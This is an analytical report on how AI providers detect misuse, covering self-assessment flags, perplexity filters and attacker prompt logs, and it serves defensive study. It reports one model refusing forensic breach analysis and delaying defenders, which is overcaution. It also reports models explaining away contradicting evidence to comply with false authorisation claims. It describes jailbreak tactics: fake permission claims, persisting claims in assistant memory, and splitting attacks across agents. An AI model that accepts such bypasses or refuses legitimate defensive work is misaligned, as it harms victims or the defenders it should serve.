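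The same reasoning applies to checks after the answer. A safeguards report from Anthropic lists offline monitoring separately from its real-time classifiers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and explains the assessment in one sentence.

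The check takes little computation because the model still has the processed conversation in memory. It adds less than 2%, according to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

On Claude Fable 5, at a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures leave out any attacks that the stronger classifier missed, so self-assessment could catch a smaller share of all harmful conversations.

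How well self-assessment works depends heavily on the model doing it. 凤凰网 reports that in a test of four model sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both at a 1% false-positive rate. Self-assessment also recognised most fraud when the training examples contained no fraud, which suggests it doesn't depend on a fixed list of known abuses.

When Anthropic tested the same signal as a live block, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. Attackers can see which wording triggers a block and keep changing the prompt until one version passes, but they get no such feedback from a hidden flag. Hiding the result would help less with a perplexity filter that used a public model such as GPT-2, because attackers could compute the score themselves.

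Review also lets Anthropic combine weak evidence. Each night its system groups the flags by organisation, and accounts with several high-priority flags in a day go to the safety team. If a customer had 100 harmless conversations a day, each with a 1% chance of a false flag, five or more false flags would occur on only about 0.3% of days. At a 78% detection rate, a customer with 20 harmful conversations in a day would get about 16 flags.

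The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a security researcher may ask alarming questions all day and collect many false flags. A person therefore still has to read the conversations. Large customers would also need a different threshold, because even a low error rate would give them many false flags.

凤凰网 reports that the method uncovered more than 100,000 serious child-abuse violations by a single customer and helped Anthropic stop a group that used Claude Code to automate romance scams. These operations depended on repeated use, so detecting them late still prevented some harm. But a single detailed answer about a weapon could be enough to cause harm, and review cannot take it back once it has reached the user, which is a good reason to keep blocking such answers as they are written.

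### Do providers use perplexity filters?

OpenAI also filters by subject. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first checks whether the content concerns a high-risk area such as biology, and if it does, a classifier that uses more compute examines it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes using prompted or fine-tuned Claude models for detection in production.

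Google tested the perplexity filter in its study as one of several baseline defences, and did not present it as part of the Gemini product. NVIDIA includes perplexity checks in its guardrails toolkit, so some businesses may well use them, but their availability doesn't show how many do. A provider that relied on a perplexity filter would also have a reason not to disclose it, because attackers who knew about it could adapt.

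### What attackers type

*Keep going bro you've got this*, published on 4 August 2026 by Cisco's security research group, Talos, describes prompt histories and settings files from attackers' machines. The attackers had used Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini and other AI tools. Most of the time they claimed to be allowed to do something, and the model complied. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks.

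Many users said they owned the target system, or were working on a bug bounty or a capture-the-flag hacking contest. Some split a job across several sessions. Others wrote the claim of authorisation into the assistant's memory so it applied to every later conversation. A toolkit called Hephaestus divided intrusions among more than a dozen agents and described each step in neutral words, so no single request looked like an attack.

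One bulk-mail operator asked a model for help sending "account update" messages to tens of millions of addresses. The model objected that this was close to phishing. When the operator claimed that the recipients were former users of the service, the model dropped its objection and explained away the dataset names that contradicted the claim. Its refusal depended on whether the recipients were former users, which it could not check. Neither deeper refusal training nor a perplexity filter would have provided that information.

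Some refusals held. Models asked several users for proof of authorisation. One model stopped helping a user who seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, but it had already supplied the basic tool for flooding websites with traffic. Another user switched to an uncensored model after a refusal, and that model completed the task.

Refusals also hinder defenders. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* reports that when Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, investigated a breach in July 2026, its main cloud model refused to analyse the forensic data, delaying the response.

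A perplexity filter might have flagged some of the attackers' prompts, since several contained misspellings or were in languages such as Turkish and Portuguese, but the same is true of many harmless prompts.

Other reports fit this picture but are weaker evidence. SecuriTricks' *How attackers are jailbreaking LLMs with CTF framing* (2026) describes several independent operators who presented exploits as contest exercises. The models copied that framing into passwords and other text in the attack code, where investigators could see it. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) quotes a forum user who said cheap jailbreak prompts were for sale on Telegram. This shows that there is some trade in jailbreaks, but not whether the prompts work or contain optimised suffixes.

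### Optimised suffixes outside the laboratory

Cisco Talos did not find elaborate tricks, which would presumably include optimised suffixes. Its post describes selected cases and doesn't count prompts by technique, so it doesn't show how common each technique is. Sharma and colleagues don't list optimised suffixes among the techniques from their red-teaming programme either. Participants couldn't compute gradients on Claude, but they could have used suffixes optimised on open models.

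Suffixes may be absent from these records partly because they transfer poorly to frontier models, as Hofer and colleagues found. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, 1,799 prompts with attacks optimised on Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% on Gemini 2.5. These rates don't separate random-token strings from readable ones. The Beam Search results are more specific because those searches targeted Gemini 2.5 directly, and they almost always failed.

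Attackers also have easier options than adversarial suffixes. They can type a false claim of permission in a few seconds, or use an uncensored model, which needs no jailbreak. Attackers rarely use suffixes today, but the method could spread if someone released a tool that made it easy, much as Telegram sellers already offer other jailbreaks. People can copy a suffix without the expertise needed to find one.

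### What the records leave out

According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), hackers had accidentally exposed the files that Talos studied. Such hackers may also be less careful in other ways, so the files may underrepresent skilled attackers. The files also concern hacking and fraud, where a claim of permission is plausible. That claim would be much less convincing in a request about nerve agents, so attackers there might need stronger techniques.

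Attackers who run open models on their own machines leave no record with a provider, and suffix attacks are easiest to develop on such models.

Providers can report only the misuse they detect, and they choose which cases to publish. Google, for example, describes a suspected Chinese group that used Gemini for reconnaissance, phishing research and help with moving through a victim's network. Such cases show what attackers wanted from the model, but not what share of attacks went unnoticed. Sharma and colleagues say they left out some details of their classifiers for security reasons. Companies also have a commercial interest in publishing successes, as security firms do in publishing threats.

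A provider could estimate how many attacks its detectors miss by having people read a random sample of unflagged conversations, but this would take a lot of work. If one unflagged conversation in 10,000 contained an attack, a sample of 30,000 would contain about three, and the reviewers would still have to recognise them.
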